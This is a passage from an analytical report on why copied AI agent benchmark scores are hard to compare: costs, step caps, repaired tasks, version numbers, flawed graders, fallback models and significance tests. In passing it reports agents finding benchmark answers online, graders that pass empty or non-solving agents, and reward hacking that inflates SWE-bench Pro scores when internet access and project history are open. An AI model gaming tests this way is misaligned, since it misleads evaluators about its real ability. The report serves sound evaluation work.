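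Benchmarks varied just as much in price. An evaluation on ScienceAgentBench cost $13 on average, and one on Online Mind2Web cost more than $450. Kapoor and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 on Online Mind2Web instead of Claude Opus 4.1 because they estimated that running Opus 4.1 would cost about $20,000, half the cost of the whole project. The most expensive models are therefore the most likely to be missing from independent tests, and a copied score may be the only one available for them.

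Logs from the runs showed that many failures had causes a success rate can't reveal. In three benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in about 40 percent of failed tasks. In eight cases, an agent found the benchmark's answers online. The logs also showed that a scaffold for the customer-service benchmark TAU-bench contained examples from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs and excluded the results.

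The leaderboard reports money and tokens but not time. Running hundreds of agents in parallel causes delays, for instance when a provider limits request rates, so the recorded times would not reflect ordinary use.

### Why dollars and tokens give different rankings

A cost in dollars is correct only for the prices on a particular day. OpenAI has cut the price of o3 by 80 percent since its release, so a run that first cost $100 would later have cost $20, with the same accuracy. An old cost plot can therefore show o3 below the frontier when current prices would put it on the frontier. Kapoor and colleagues calculated their costs with the prices of September 24, 2025, and the leaderboard's page for *SWE-bench Verified Mini* lets readers enter new prices and recalculate.

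Caching discounts also make costs harder to compare. An agent resends the earlier conversation to the model at each step, and many providers charge less for input they have recently processed. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the input totals 2.55 million tokens, but only 100,000 are new. If repeated input costs a tenth of the normal price, the input bill falls by about 86 percent. The discount normally applies only while the beginning of the text stays the same, so a scaffold that rewrites old messages can lose it. Two testers with identical token counts may report very different costs if only one accounts for caching.

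Token counts don't change when prices do, but they don't measure what an agent costs to run. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for accuracy and tokens on three of eight benchmarks, but on the frontier for accuracy and dollars on only one. It used few tokens for its accuracy, but each token was expensive. A researcher interested in how efficiently a model works may prefer to compare tokens, while a customer needs to compare dollars.

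On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion, so Sonnet 5 would have cost less only if its average price per token had been below 30 percent of Opus 5's. Token counts from different scaffolds may not be directly comparable. Vats and Golev found a 40-fold difference between scaffolds, but part of it may come from how the scaffolds count tokens.

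### Equal caps or enough room to finish

The case for equal caps is that they stop a developer from buying a higher score and match the situation of a user with a fixed budget or deadline. But a cap that is equal in one unit is unequal in others. Agents can do different amounts of work in the same number of steps, how much they can do in the same time depends on the service, and the same amount of money buys ten times as many tokens from one model as from another.

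Tight caps also affect some models much more than others. In *CLASHarness*, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the 20-step cap in 89.2 percent of rounds, while Claude Opus 5 reached it in only 0.5 percent. Doubling the cap raised Gemini's pass rate by 10.0 points and Opus 5's by 1.8. The 20-step scores therefore penalize Gemini for being slow as well as for being wrong. This is reasonable if the test is meant partly to measure speed, but misleading if readers take the scores to show what each model can eventually do.

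If each agent can use as many resources as it needs, the test comes closer to measuring that ability, but an accuracy score alone doesn't show large differences in efficiency. On *OSWorld 2.0*, whose tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6 percent within 500 steps and GPT-5.5 about 13 percent. GPT-5.5 used less than a fifth as many tokens in total, and less than about a third as many per completed task. Opus 4.8 is the better choice for someone who needs the most tasks done, but GPT-5.5 may be better for someone who pays by the token and can accept more failures.

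Terminal-Bench 4.0's approach is the better default for general comparisons. Its limit is high enough that it rarely determines the outcome, and testers can report cost and tokens next to the score. Readers with a lower budget can then estimate their own S(L) from the logs. However, stuck agents may run for hours, which is expensive, so academic groups may have to use tighter caps. Equal caps are better when the budget is part of the question, as in a contest with fixed hardware.

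An author who copies a score can't choose its limit, but can often tell how much the limit mattered. If the agent didn't know its limit, raising it can only change the runs that reached it. If 2 percent of runs reached the limit, a higher one could have added at most 2 points, apart from chance. If 89 percent did, as with Gemini 3.5 Flash, readers can infer little from the score about how the agent would do with more steps. Claude Opus 5 gained 1.8 points although only 0.5 percent of its rounds reached the limit, so part of the gain is probably chance.

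## Tasks, graders and models that change under the same name

Two testers can use the same scaffold, settings and limits and still give an agent different tests. Benchmark maintainers repair and remove tasks, testers skip tasks that they can't run or afford, graders change, and developers alter the service behind a model's name. The benchmark and model names in a table often stay the same after such a change.

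### Repaired tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1

On May 6, 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which repairs 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. The score of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 rose the most, by 12.1 points. Because both versions have 89 tasks, the version number is the only sign that the test changed.

Buchanan and colleagues, who developed the repairs, found three kinds of defect, and some tasks had more than one. In 16 tasks, the instructions did not match the tests. Twelve relied on packages, websites or other outside resources that had changed since the release. Eight had an unsuitable environment, often with too little memory or time for a correct solution to run reliably.

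Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions to measure the effect of the repairs. The table shows the average pass rates in percent on six of the repaired tasks.

| Task | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5.0 | 80.0 |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5.0 | 69.2 |
| polyglot-rust-c | 5.0 | 66.7 |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | 15.0 | 66.7 |
| sam-cell-seg | 0.0 | 53.3 |
| overfull-hbox | 53.3 | 36.7 |

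On the first five tasks in the table, the old tests had often rejected agents' valid solutions. On overfull-hbox, a faulty build had left the grader without a correct answer to compare with, so it accepted work that the repaired grader rejects. The pass rate fell on ten of the 28 tasks. Together, the changes add about 4.2 points to the average score on the whole benchmark, and the first five tasks account for 3.4 of those points.

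The repairs did not help every agent equally. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so weak agents rarely solved them even in version 2.1, and the two weakest agents scored lower than before. Buchanan and colleagues fitted a line to the 19 pairs of scores:

score in 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × score in 2.0

The line predicts 64.5 percent in version 2.1 for an agent that scored 60 percent in version 2.0. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored more than 7 points above the line's prediction and rose three places in the ranking, so the line is a poor way to convert a copied score.

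The order of the agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (identical orders would give 1). A mismatch between the two versions matters little if the agents are 30 points apart, but it can decide the result between close competitors. An author who runs a new agent on version 2.1 and copies a baseline's score from version 2.0 may give the new agent a lead that comes entirely from the repairs.

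The Chinese developer Z.ai had already published its own repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified. Z.ai altered the environments of all 89 tasks so that they would run properly with Claude Code, and reports that this raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4 to 57.9 percent. It also corrected 11 tasks whose instructions and tests disagreed, usually by adding the test's hidden requirement to the instructions. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the test to accept any correct solution, because stating the requirement gives the agent part of the answer. Two careful repairs of the same task can therefore differ in difficulty.

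### Version numbers that show what to rerun

Snorkel AI, a data company that contributes to the benchmark, lists five releases of Terminal-Bench.

| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder tasks |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 28 tasks repaired |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New set of tasks |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | Eight tasks removed, 19 repaired, new resource limits |

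Terminal-Bench scores fell sharply with the new tasks in version 3.0. Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code scores 83.8 percent on version 2.1 and 33.8 percent on version 3.0. Readers are unlikely to mistake a 50-point drop for a decline in the model, but they could more easily miss smaller effects, such as a change in ranking. Grok 4.5 leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 0.4 points on version 2.1 and trails it by 3.3 points on version 3.0.

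Terminal-Bench's earlier policy, *Versioning*, based version numbers on how the team stored its files. The first two numbers identified a branch of the code, and the third counted changes within that branch. Since version 4.0, according to Terminal-Bench, the numbers have indicated what users should do with old results.

| Example of a new version | What changed | What old results need |
|---|---|---|
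| 4.0.0 to 5.0.0 | Tasks, prompts, data, tools or resources | A new run |
| 4.0.0 to 4.1.0 | The grader | New grading of the saved work |
| 4.0.0 to 4.0.1 | Documentation or other details that don't affect scores | Nothing |

The August release became 4.0 instead of 3.1 because it changed the resources and removed tasks, and both changes require new runs.

Each task also has its own version, so testers can update a leaderboard entry by running only the new or significantly changed tasks. If only the grader has changed, they don't have to rerun the agent, because the software has saved the agent's finished work since version 3.0 and they can apply the corrected tests to that. Someone who copied only an average has neither the saved work nor the results for individual tasks, so they can't update the score to the new version.

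Removing tasks can change a score even if the agent's work stays the same. An agent that solves 25 of the 74 tasks in version 3.0 scores 33.8 percent. If it had solved two of the eight removed tasks, its score would rise to 23 of 66, or 34.8 percent. If it had solved all eight, its score would fall to 17 of 66, or 25.8 percent. The team removed two tasks because all the latest models always solved them, two because models refused them, two because solutions had become public, and two because of unresolved problems. Dropping the refused tasks helps the models that had refused them.

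Terminal-Bench asks developers to name the exact benchmark version in their model cards and to refer readers to that version's leaderboard. "Terminal-Bench 3" is too vague, because the team planned to add, remove and update tasks under that name.

### Scores from part of a benchmark

Epoch AI's scores for SWE-bench Verified cover 484 of the 500 tasks. The other 16 did not run reliably on its systems, for example because their tests needed internet access. According to Epoch AI's notes, OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic used all 500 for later releases.

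A reader can calculate how much the missing tasks could matter. If a tester runs m of n tasks and the agent's success rate on them is s, then

s × m/n ≤ score on all n tasks ≤ s × m/n + (n − m)/n

If an agent scored 75 percent on 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, its score on all 500 would be between about 71.6 percent, if it failed every missing task, and 76.2 percent, if it solved them all. Leaving out tasks usually changes the score much less than this range allows. GPT-5 mini scored 59.9 percent on all 500 tasks in the benchmark team's own runs, and removing the 16 tasks that Epoch AI excludes would have lowered its score to 59.8 percent.

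Testers who leave out tasks to save money usually leave out far more. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, so scores near 50 percent have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Other subsets leave out particular kinds of work, and their scores don't show how an agent handles the omitted tasks. For example, Terminal-Bench publishes parts of version 3.0 for testers whose systems lack graphics processors or can't run several containers per task.

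SWE-bench Pro has a public set of 731 tasks and a private set of 276. Deng and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 23.1 percent on the public set and 14.9 on the private one, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7 and 17.8. GPT-5 therefore leads by 0.4 points on the public set and trails by 2.9 on the private one. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but GPT-5's 8.2-point drop is larger than many gaps between competing models. The private tasks come from companies' unpublished code, so they may be harder, or models may have seen less of that code in training.

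### Graders that reward the wrong work

An agent's score also depends on whether the grader judges its work correctly. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two requirements. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can solve a task only by having the ability being tested. It has outcome validity if the grader passes the work exactly when the agent has succeeded. The paper turns these requirements into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applies it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

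The customer-service benchmark tau-bench shows how large such an error can be. Its airline section includes requests that an agent should turn down, such as changing a nonrefundable ticket. The grader also passed agents that gave an empty response to these requests, so an agent that did nothing scored 38 percent, higher than the 35 percent scored by an agent based on GPT-4o. The error favors agents that give up easily, so fixing the grader could change the agents' ranking as well as their scores.

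Zhu, Jin and colleagues found errors of very different sizes in other benchmarks. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100 percent without solving any task. KernelBench, a test of code for graphics processors, overestimated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because it tried too few kinds of input. WebArena, a web-navigation benchmark, overestimated performance by 5.2 percent because of how it matched text.

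Graders can also be too strict, as when CORE-Bench rejected correct answers from Opus 4.5. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI describes a task about formatting a table of contents. The instructions show one space before a vertical bar, but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails. OpenAI's automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Reviewers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of software engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, which is between these two results. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit of the whole set that estimated that 15 to 24 percent of tasks are unsolvable.

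Agents can pass some broken tasks. The best pass rate on the benchmark is 80.3 percent, so if 30 percent of the tasks are broken, the top agent must have passed at least a third of those. Some broken tasks have weak tests that accept incomplete fixes, and an agent could pass others by guessing the hidden requirement or finding a leaked solution. Bad tasks can therefore raise one agent's score and lower another's.

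Measuring speed is even harder than checking whether code works. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examined three benchmarks in which agents try to make existing programs run faster. It ran the official reference solutions for 740 tasks on four types of Google Cloud machine.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Tasks whose reference solution met the rules in every run | Share |
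|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 39 | 38% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 11 | 8% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 411 | 83% |

On the other tasks, the reference solution failed the benchmark's requirements in at least one run. SWE-Perf had the worst results, partly because many of its reference solutions barely change the running time, so small fluctuations determine whether they count as improvements. An agent's score on these tasks may depend on which machine the tester uses.

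The rule that combines the task results into one score also affects the ranking. Eight submissions appear on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards, and the two official rankings order 9 of the 28 possible pairs differently. Some of these differences may come from the different tasks, but SWE-fficiency's rule also gives the ten worst tasks between 58.5 and 82.8 percent of the total weight, although they make up only 2 percent of the benchmark. A change in a few tasks could therefore move a submission far up or down the ranking.

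Some benchmarks use another model as the judge, so replacing that model changes the grader. Ehrenberg (2026) announced in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* that the coding benchmark Senior SWE-Bench had switched to a panel of judge models to make its grades more consistent. The benchmark kept its name, so readers need a score's date to know how it was graded.

### Claude Fable and its fallback models

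Anthropic's classifiers screen requests to Claude Fable 5 for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and AI engineering. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that what happens to a flagged request depends on how the tester reaches the model. In Claude Code, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers automatically, and only a separate log entry records the switch. Through Anthropic's API, Fable 5 refuses, and the tester can either send the request to Opus 4.8 or count the task as a failure. Two scaffolds can therefore give different scores partly because a different model did some of the work.

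Fable 5.1 has the same problem. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a run in which Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 handled refused requests. These fallback models helped in 23 of 267 attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (three attempts at each of the 89 tasks) and with 195 of the 262 tasks on SRE Bench. Vals AI published the scores in the first two rows of the table, and the third row is calculated from its counts.

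| Treatment of attempts with fallback help | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as usual | 85.02% | 22.90% |
| Count them all as failures | 79.03% | 10.69% |
| Leave them out | 86.5% | 41.8% |

The first row shows what a customer gets with the fallback on, and the second shows the same with it off. The third comes closest to measuring Fable 5.1 alone, but it covers only the tasks the classifiers let through, which may be easier or harder than the rest. On SRE Bench, that leaves just 67 tasks.

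The choice also affects the ranking. In Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), Fable 5.1 ranks fourth with 85.02 percent. With 79.03 percent, it would tie for tenth with GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3 Max. Fable 5 scored 80.52 percent on the same list, 4.5 points below Fable 5.1. Part of this improvement may come from the fallback models, since Fable 5 could use only Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 could also use the newer Opus 5.

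Testers have no common rule for whether Fable 5's scores should include answers from Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis included them, while Vals AI published results both with and without them. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, also reported a separate score of 22.8 percent for the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone. A copied score for a Fable model is therefore hard to interpret unless the author also states which rule the score follows.

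Even without a fallback, a model's name may not identify one fixed model, because developers can release updated versions under the same name. Some identifiers include a date for this reason. The public ranking of SWE-bench Pro lists `claude-opus-4-5-20251101` with a date but "claude-4-5-Sonnet" without one. A date helps identify the model's weights, but Anthropic can adjust the classifiers used with them at any time, so a tester who reruns the same snapshot a month later may get more or fewer refusals.

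### Evaluators that revise their own setups

On February 12, 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits of its SWE-bench Verified setup and named the new setup version 2.0.0. It reran important models, and their scores improved significantly. Its main graph now leaves out results from older versions. The change log doesn't give an average gain, and adding one to old scores would be unreliable because scaffolds affect models differently.

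An author could easily mix scores from the two setups by accident. A January 2026 paper might cite Epoch AI's score for one model, and Epoch AI's website might list a newer model tested in March. Both scores would have the same evaluator, benchmark and number of tasks, but the newer model would have had the better setup.

Scale Labs' page for SWE-bench Pro contains both old and new results. The text gives GPT-5 a score of 23.3 percent, while the ranking lists the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5, at high effort, with 41.78 percent. According to a note, some entries had a cost cap and a 50-turn limit, while the others had no cost cap and a 250-turn limit. The looser limits probably explain much of the difference.

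The benchmarks behind a combined score can also change. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index dropped SWE-bench Pro in mid-June 2026, so index scores from before and after that date cover different tests.

### What identifies a test

To show that two scores come from the same test, an author needs six details in addition to the scaffold, settings and limits.

| Detail | What it identifies |
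|---|---|
| Version tag, such as `terminal-bench@4.0.0` | The release of the benchmark |
| Task list | The tasks that count toward the score, including any exclusions |
| Grader version | The tests, any judge model and the scoring rule |
| Container digest | The exact software that the agent starts with |
| Model snapshot and fallback rule | The model or models that did the work |
| Run date | The state of websites, packages and model services during the run |

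A container digest is a short code calculated from the full contents of a container image. If a single file in the image changes, the digest changes too, even if the maintainer keeps the same name for the image.

The digest can't cover anything the agent or the tests download during the run. Although Terminal-Bench 2.0 used fixed container images, 12 of its tasks still broke or changed because of outside resources. Of the six details, only the run date can reveal this kind of change.

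Zhu, Jin and colleagues recommend freezing the whole environment when a benchmark is released and avoiding live websites. The Terminal-Bench team instead allows internet access in version 3.0, because it wants to test agents with all their usual tools. A frozen environment is better for comparing scores from different months, but it can't show how well an agent handles current software and websites.

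When the benchmark version, scaffold name and model name all match, two testers' scores can still be nearly identical or far apart. For Fable 5 in Terminus-2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the official Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists 80.4 percent and Vals AI lists 80.52. For GPT-5.5 in Codex on the same version, the official leaderboard lists 83.4 percent and Vals AI lists 57.30, a gap of 26 points. Neither list includes the reasoning effort or the version of Codex. A difference in either could explain the gap, as could a fault in one of the setups. The two scores for GPT-5.5 in Terminus-2 are only 1.8 points apart, so the cause probably has to do with how one of the testers ran Codex.

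### How long a copied score stays usable

Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, argue that every score should have an expiration date. They propose a few weeks for weak evidence, such as ratings by crowd workers, and months for controlled studies. One reason is contamination, which occurs when test questions end up in the training data of newer models. They cite an estimate that this makes fixed test sets useless within 6 to 12 months. They don't support their proposal with a large empirical test, and they acknowledge that developers could rerun a benchmark just to make a result look fresh.

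The change log is a better guide than a fixed age limit to whether an agent benchmark score is still usable. Epoch AI's scores from February 11, 2026 were out of date one day later. Its scores from February 12 were still comparable with new ones after March 6, because Epoch AI did not expect any of its three updates in between to affect existing scores.

Age still matters when tasks are public or depend on live resources. A newer model may have seen the solutions in training, which gives it an advantage over an older model even if the benchmark hasn't changed. In that case, the older model's copied score is still accurate and the newer model's score overstates its ability, so rerunning the older model would not solve the problem.

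Copied scores now become outdated within months. Terminal-Bench 2.0 was the latest version for about six months, version 2.1 for about two and version 3.0 for about one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro in February, and OpenAI withdrew that recommendation less than a year later. Vals AI has archived SWE-bench Verified and no longer runs Terminal-Bench 2.1 on new models. An author comparing a new model with an older one may therefore find that the two have scores only on different versions of a benchmark.

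If the author has per-task results for the older model, they may still be able to compare the two models on the tasks that didn't change. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, for example, left 61 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 unchanged. If the author has only the older model's average, they have to rerun that model or find a score for it on the newer version of the benchmark.

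## When a gap between an own run and a copied score is evidence

The gap between an own run and a copied score has three parts:

observed gap = true difference + setup difference + chance

Suppose an author runs a new system and copies a baseline's score. The gap between the two scores combines the true difference, the setup difference and chance. The true difference is how far the new system would outscore the baseline if both ran in the author's setup on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. The setup difference is how much the baseline's score would change if the baseline ran in the author's setup instead of its original one. Chance covers lucky runs and the particular tasks the benchmark happens to contain.

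In CAIS's reruns of SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points in Terminus-2. OpenAI's score for GPT-5.4 is 7.2 points higher than the CAIS rerun, a setup difference of −7.2 for the comparison. A table that copied OpenAI's score would therefore show a gap of 6.2 − 7.2 = −1.0, putting Claude Opus 4.6 1.0 point behind. Both estimates also contain some chance. Readers of the mixed table would see only the −1.0, which is evidence about the two systems only if the setup difference and chance are too small to explain it.

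### Chance, with and without per-task results

Suppose two agents score 79.2 and 78.8 percent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which means they solved 396 and 394 tasks. For someone who knows only these averages, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.792 × 0.208 / 500 + 0.788 × 0.212 / 500) ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 points. A gap is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors, here about 5 points. The actual gap is 0.4 points.

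This formula treats the agents as if they had taken two separate exams. In fact they worked on the same tasks, and agents tend to find the same tasks easy. An author with per-task results for both can make a paired comparison, which uses only the tasks where the agents disagree. If only the first agent solved b tasks, only the second solved c, and there are n tasks in total, the standard error is

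√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

With b = 20 and c = 18, the standard error of the gap is about 1.2 points, so a gap of 2.4 points would be significant, far more than the 0.4 points here. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for such data, compares the split with coin flips. In 38 flips, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 18 happens 87 percent of the time.

Real submissions look much like this example. Liu and colleagues report that the top two submissions on SWE-bench Verified each solved 396 tasks, but 36 tasks were solved by only one of the two. They applied McNemar's test to the 29 pairs of adjacent submissions in the top 30 and found no significant difference in any pair. The median pair differed by one task in total score and had 61 tasks that only one submission solved. On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and a much wider range of scores, 14 of 23 adjacent pairs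 differed significantly.

A copied average rules out the paired test because it gives the number of tasks the baseline solved but not which ones. If two agents solved 396 and 394 tasks, their results could differ on as few as 2 tasks or as many as 210, so the standard error could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.9 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes how to calculate the paired standard error without the full lists, using the correlation between the two systems' results, and recommends publishing these correlations. Published correlations only cover pairs that someone has already tested together, so they can't include a baseline's correlation with a system that didn't exist yet.

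*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for such cases. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, the paired standard error was usually close to the standard error of a single score, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate. In the example, this gives 1.8 points, which is between the two earlier figures. The rule assumes that both systems attempted each of the same tasks once and have similar scores.

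Readers can dismiss very small leads without any such estimate. With one attempt per task, a lead of fewer than six tasks is never significant at the 5 percent level under the exact version of McNemar's test. If two equally good agents differ on five tasks, the same agent wins all five 6.25 percent of the time by chance. With six tasks, this happens 3.1 percent of the time. Six tasks are 1.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, but 6.7 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89.

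Reliable detection also requires a larger difference than significance does. For an 80 percent chance of detection, the real difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. In the example, that is 7.2 points with averages only and 3.5 points with per-task results. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, studied 40 pairs of models from a leaderboard of single-answer tests and found that paired comparisons, which use per-question results, needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than unpaired ones.

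Repeated runs also reduce the effect of chance, but an author comparing a new system with a copied score can repeat only the new system's runs. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, scores on SWE-bench Verified typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across identical runs. The gap between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 2.1 points from this source alone. If the author averages ten runs of the new system but the copied score comes from one run, that figure falls only to 1.6 points. Ten runs of each system would reduce it to 0.7.

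SWE-bench publishes per-task results for its submissions, so an author can sometimes download the baseline's results and do a paired test. A significant result would show that the two configurations perform differently, but not whether the agent or the setup caused the difference.

### Huang's study of leaderboard ranks

In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (September 2026), independent researcher Huang examines what conclusions public agent rankings can support when most of the underlying records are available. Huang treats every rank as a claim that one agent is better than another and checks that claim pair by pair.

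The procedure starts with a target, which specifies the mix of tasks and the source of the grades. Huang checks that both agents have results for every kind of task in the target, reweights their scores to match it, and calculates a 95 percent interval for the gap by resampling the tasks. An agent wins only if the interval excludes zero and its lead is at least 2 points. Each pair then gets the first label in this list that applies.

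| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Unsupported | The target includes a kind of task that one agent never attempted |
| Verifier-sensitive | Expert grades and automatic grades pick different winners |
| Underpowered | The interval includes zero, or the gap is under 2 points |
| Target-sensitive | Reweighting reverses the winner or moves the gap by more than 2 points, and chance does not explain the change |
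| Stable | None of the other labels applies |

In simulations with a known answer, the procedure chose the right label at least 95.7 percent of the time.

For SWE-bench Verified, Huang's target weights the 12 software projects behind the tasks equally. Live-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.5 solved 79.2 percent of the tasks, and TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code solved 78.8 percent. With equal weights, their scores are 76.8 and 78.0 percent, which reverses the order. But the intervals for these weighted scores, 69.0 to 83.3 and 69.4 to 84.6, overlap heavily, so neither order is well supported.

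Of the 45 pairs among the top ten submissions, Huang labels 5 stable, 1 target-sensitive and 39 underpowered. Even the 5 stable pairs are uncertain, because 45 tests at the 5 percent level would produce about two false winners if all the agents were equally good. When Huang widens the intervals to allow for this, no pair has a clear winner.

Equal weighting probably accounts for some of the underpowered labels. A project with few tasks counts as much as one with many, so luck on a few tasks can move the whole score. The intervals are about ±7 points for the reweighted scores, compared with ±3.6 for the ordinary scores. However, Liu and colleagues used the ordinary scores and also found no significant difference between any neighboring agents in the ranking. Among all 435 pairs in the top thirty, they found 194 significant differences, or 41 after correcting for the number of tests, so it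 is often possible to distinguish agents that are further apart in the ranking.

Huang also examined tau2-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark tau-bench. Four systems had results in all three areas compared (airline, retail and telecom), and all six pairwise comparisons between them were underpowered. Scores were 17.7 to 20.4 points higher with pass@4 than with pass@1, a difference much larger than the smallest gap each comparison could detect. In the telecom area, o4-mini's pass@1 ranged from 42.1 to 98.9 percent across the benchmark's four run modes.

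Cost can change the choice of system even when the scores stay the same. Huang subtracted a penalty from each score for every dollar spent per conversation, and raised the penalty until the preferred system changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first until the penalty reached 5.14 percentage points of success per dollar, when o4-mini overtook it. This means o4-mini is the better choice unless a solved task is worth more than about $19. The switching point is uncertain because it is calculated from scores that the test could not distinguish.

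Huang's labels account for chance and the choice of tasks, but not for the setup. A stable label means that one complete configuration outscored another, and Huang makes no claim about whether the model or the scaffold caused the lead.

### Estimating the setup difference with an anchor run

An author can estimate the difference between the original setup and their own with an anchor run, which is a rerun of a baseline that already has a published score. The offset is the published score minus the rerun score. If the baseline scored 7 points higher in the original setup, the offset is +7. If every system had the same offset, the author could subtract 7 from each of the other scores copied from that source.

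The SWE-bench Pro reruns by CAIS show how well this works. They give five offsets for the shared scaffold, Terminus-2, and three for OpenAI's own scaffold.

| Model | Reported minus Terminus-2 rerun | Reported minus Codex CLI rerun |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.2 | +3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +16.1 | +3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +15.0 | +0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −3.3 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.2 | – |

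Each offset has a standard error of about 2.6 points, calculated from the averages on 731 tasks. The three GPT-5.4 offsets in Terminus-2 are too large to be due to chance, but the other five could all be due to chance.

If an author could do only one anchor run in Terminus-2 and chose GPT-5.4, they would predict the other four models' Terminus-2 scores by subtracting 7.2 points from each model's reported score.

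| Model | Reported | Corrected by 7.2 | Actual rerun | Error before correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 47.2 | 38.3 | +16.1 | +8.9 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4 | 45.2 | 37.4 | +15.0 | +7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4 | 46.2 | 56.7 | −3.3 | −10.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6 | 44.4 | 51.4 | +0.2 | −7.0 |

The correction improves the predictions for OpenAI's models but worsens those for Anthropic's, and the average size of the error barely changes, from 8.65 to 8.55 points. Subtracting the same number from every copied score also leaves their order unchanged, so no such correction could show that Opus 4.6 beats all the GPT-5.4 models in Terminus-2. One offset can't correct the whole table because the effect of a scaffold depends on the model.

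An anchor works better when it closely resembles the baseline that needs correcting. Using GPT-5.4 mini as the anchor for nano gives an error of 1.1 points, and using Opus 4.5 for Opus 4.6 gives an error of 3.5 points, which chance could explain. A comparison with baselines from several developers therefore needs at least one anchor for each developer, and preferably two, to check whether the offsets agree.

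Matching the scaffold helped more than any correction did. When CAIS switched from Terminus-2 to Codex CLI, the average offset for the three GPT-5.4 models fell from 12.8 to 2.3 points. This evidence covers only OpenAI's models. Using each developer's own scaffold also suits comparisons of complete agent systems better than comparisons of models.

Offsets can vary widely between models even when the scaffold's name stays the same. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* compares two versions of the SWE-bench Pro setup at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. The stricter version, which limited internet access and hid the projects' histories, lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by less than 1 point, Claude Opus 4.8 by 14.1 points and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, by 20.7 points. An author who used Opus 4.6 as the anchor would have concluded that the two versions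 were equivalent.

Composer scores 74.7 percent in the looser version, which is higher than Opus 4.8's 73.0 percent in the stricter one, although Opus leads by at least 12 points when both run in the same version.

A correction also adds noise, because both of the anchor's scores vary by chance. On 731 tasks, the standard error of a gap between two scores near 50 percent is about 2.6 points without a correction and 3.7 with one, if the errors are independent, so the smallest significant gap rises from 5.1 to 7.2 points. Correcting for an offset of 2 or 3 points can therefore add more error than it removes. It is better to report such an offset as a sign that the two setups roughly agree.

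Authors who can't do an anchor run can look for systems with two published scores on the same test. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training an open model, found GPT-OSS-120B listed at 58.29 on a conversation test in NVIDIA's report and at 45.34 on the benchmark owner's leaderboard. Anyone who copied a baseline from either source would then know that the two could differ by 13 points. *Rufus-Air* calls its own table "a comparison with publicly reported results".

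### How large a gap must be

Even a rough limit on the setup difference can be enough to support a claim. Let d be the most that the baseline could plausibly gain by moving from its original setup to the author's. The new system's lead is then convincing if

observed gap > d + 1.96 × standard error

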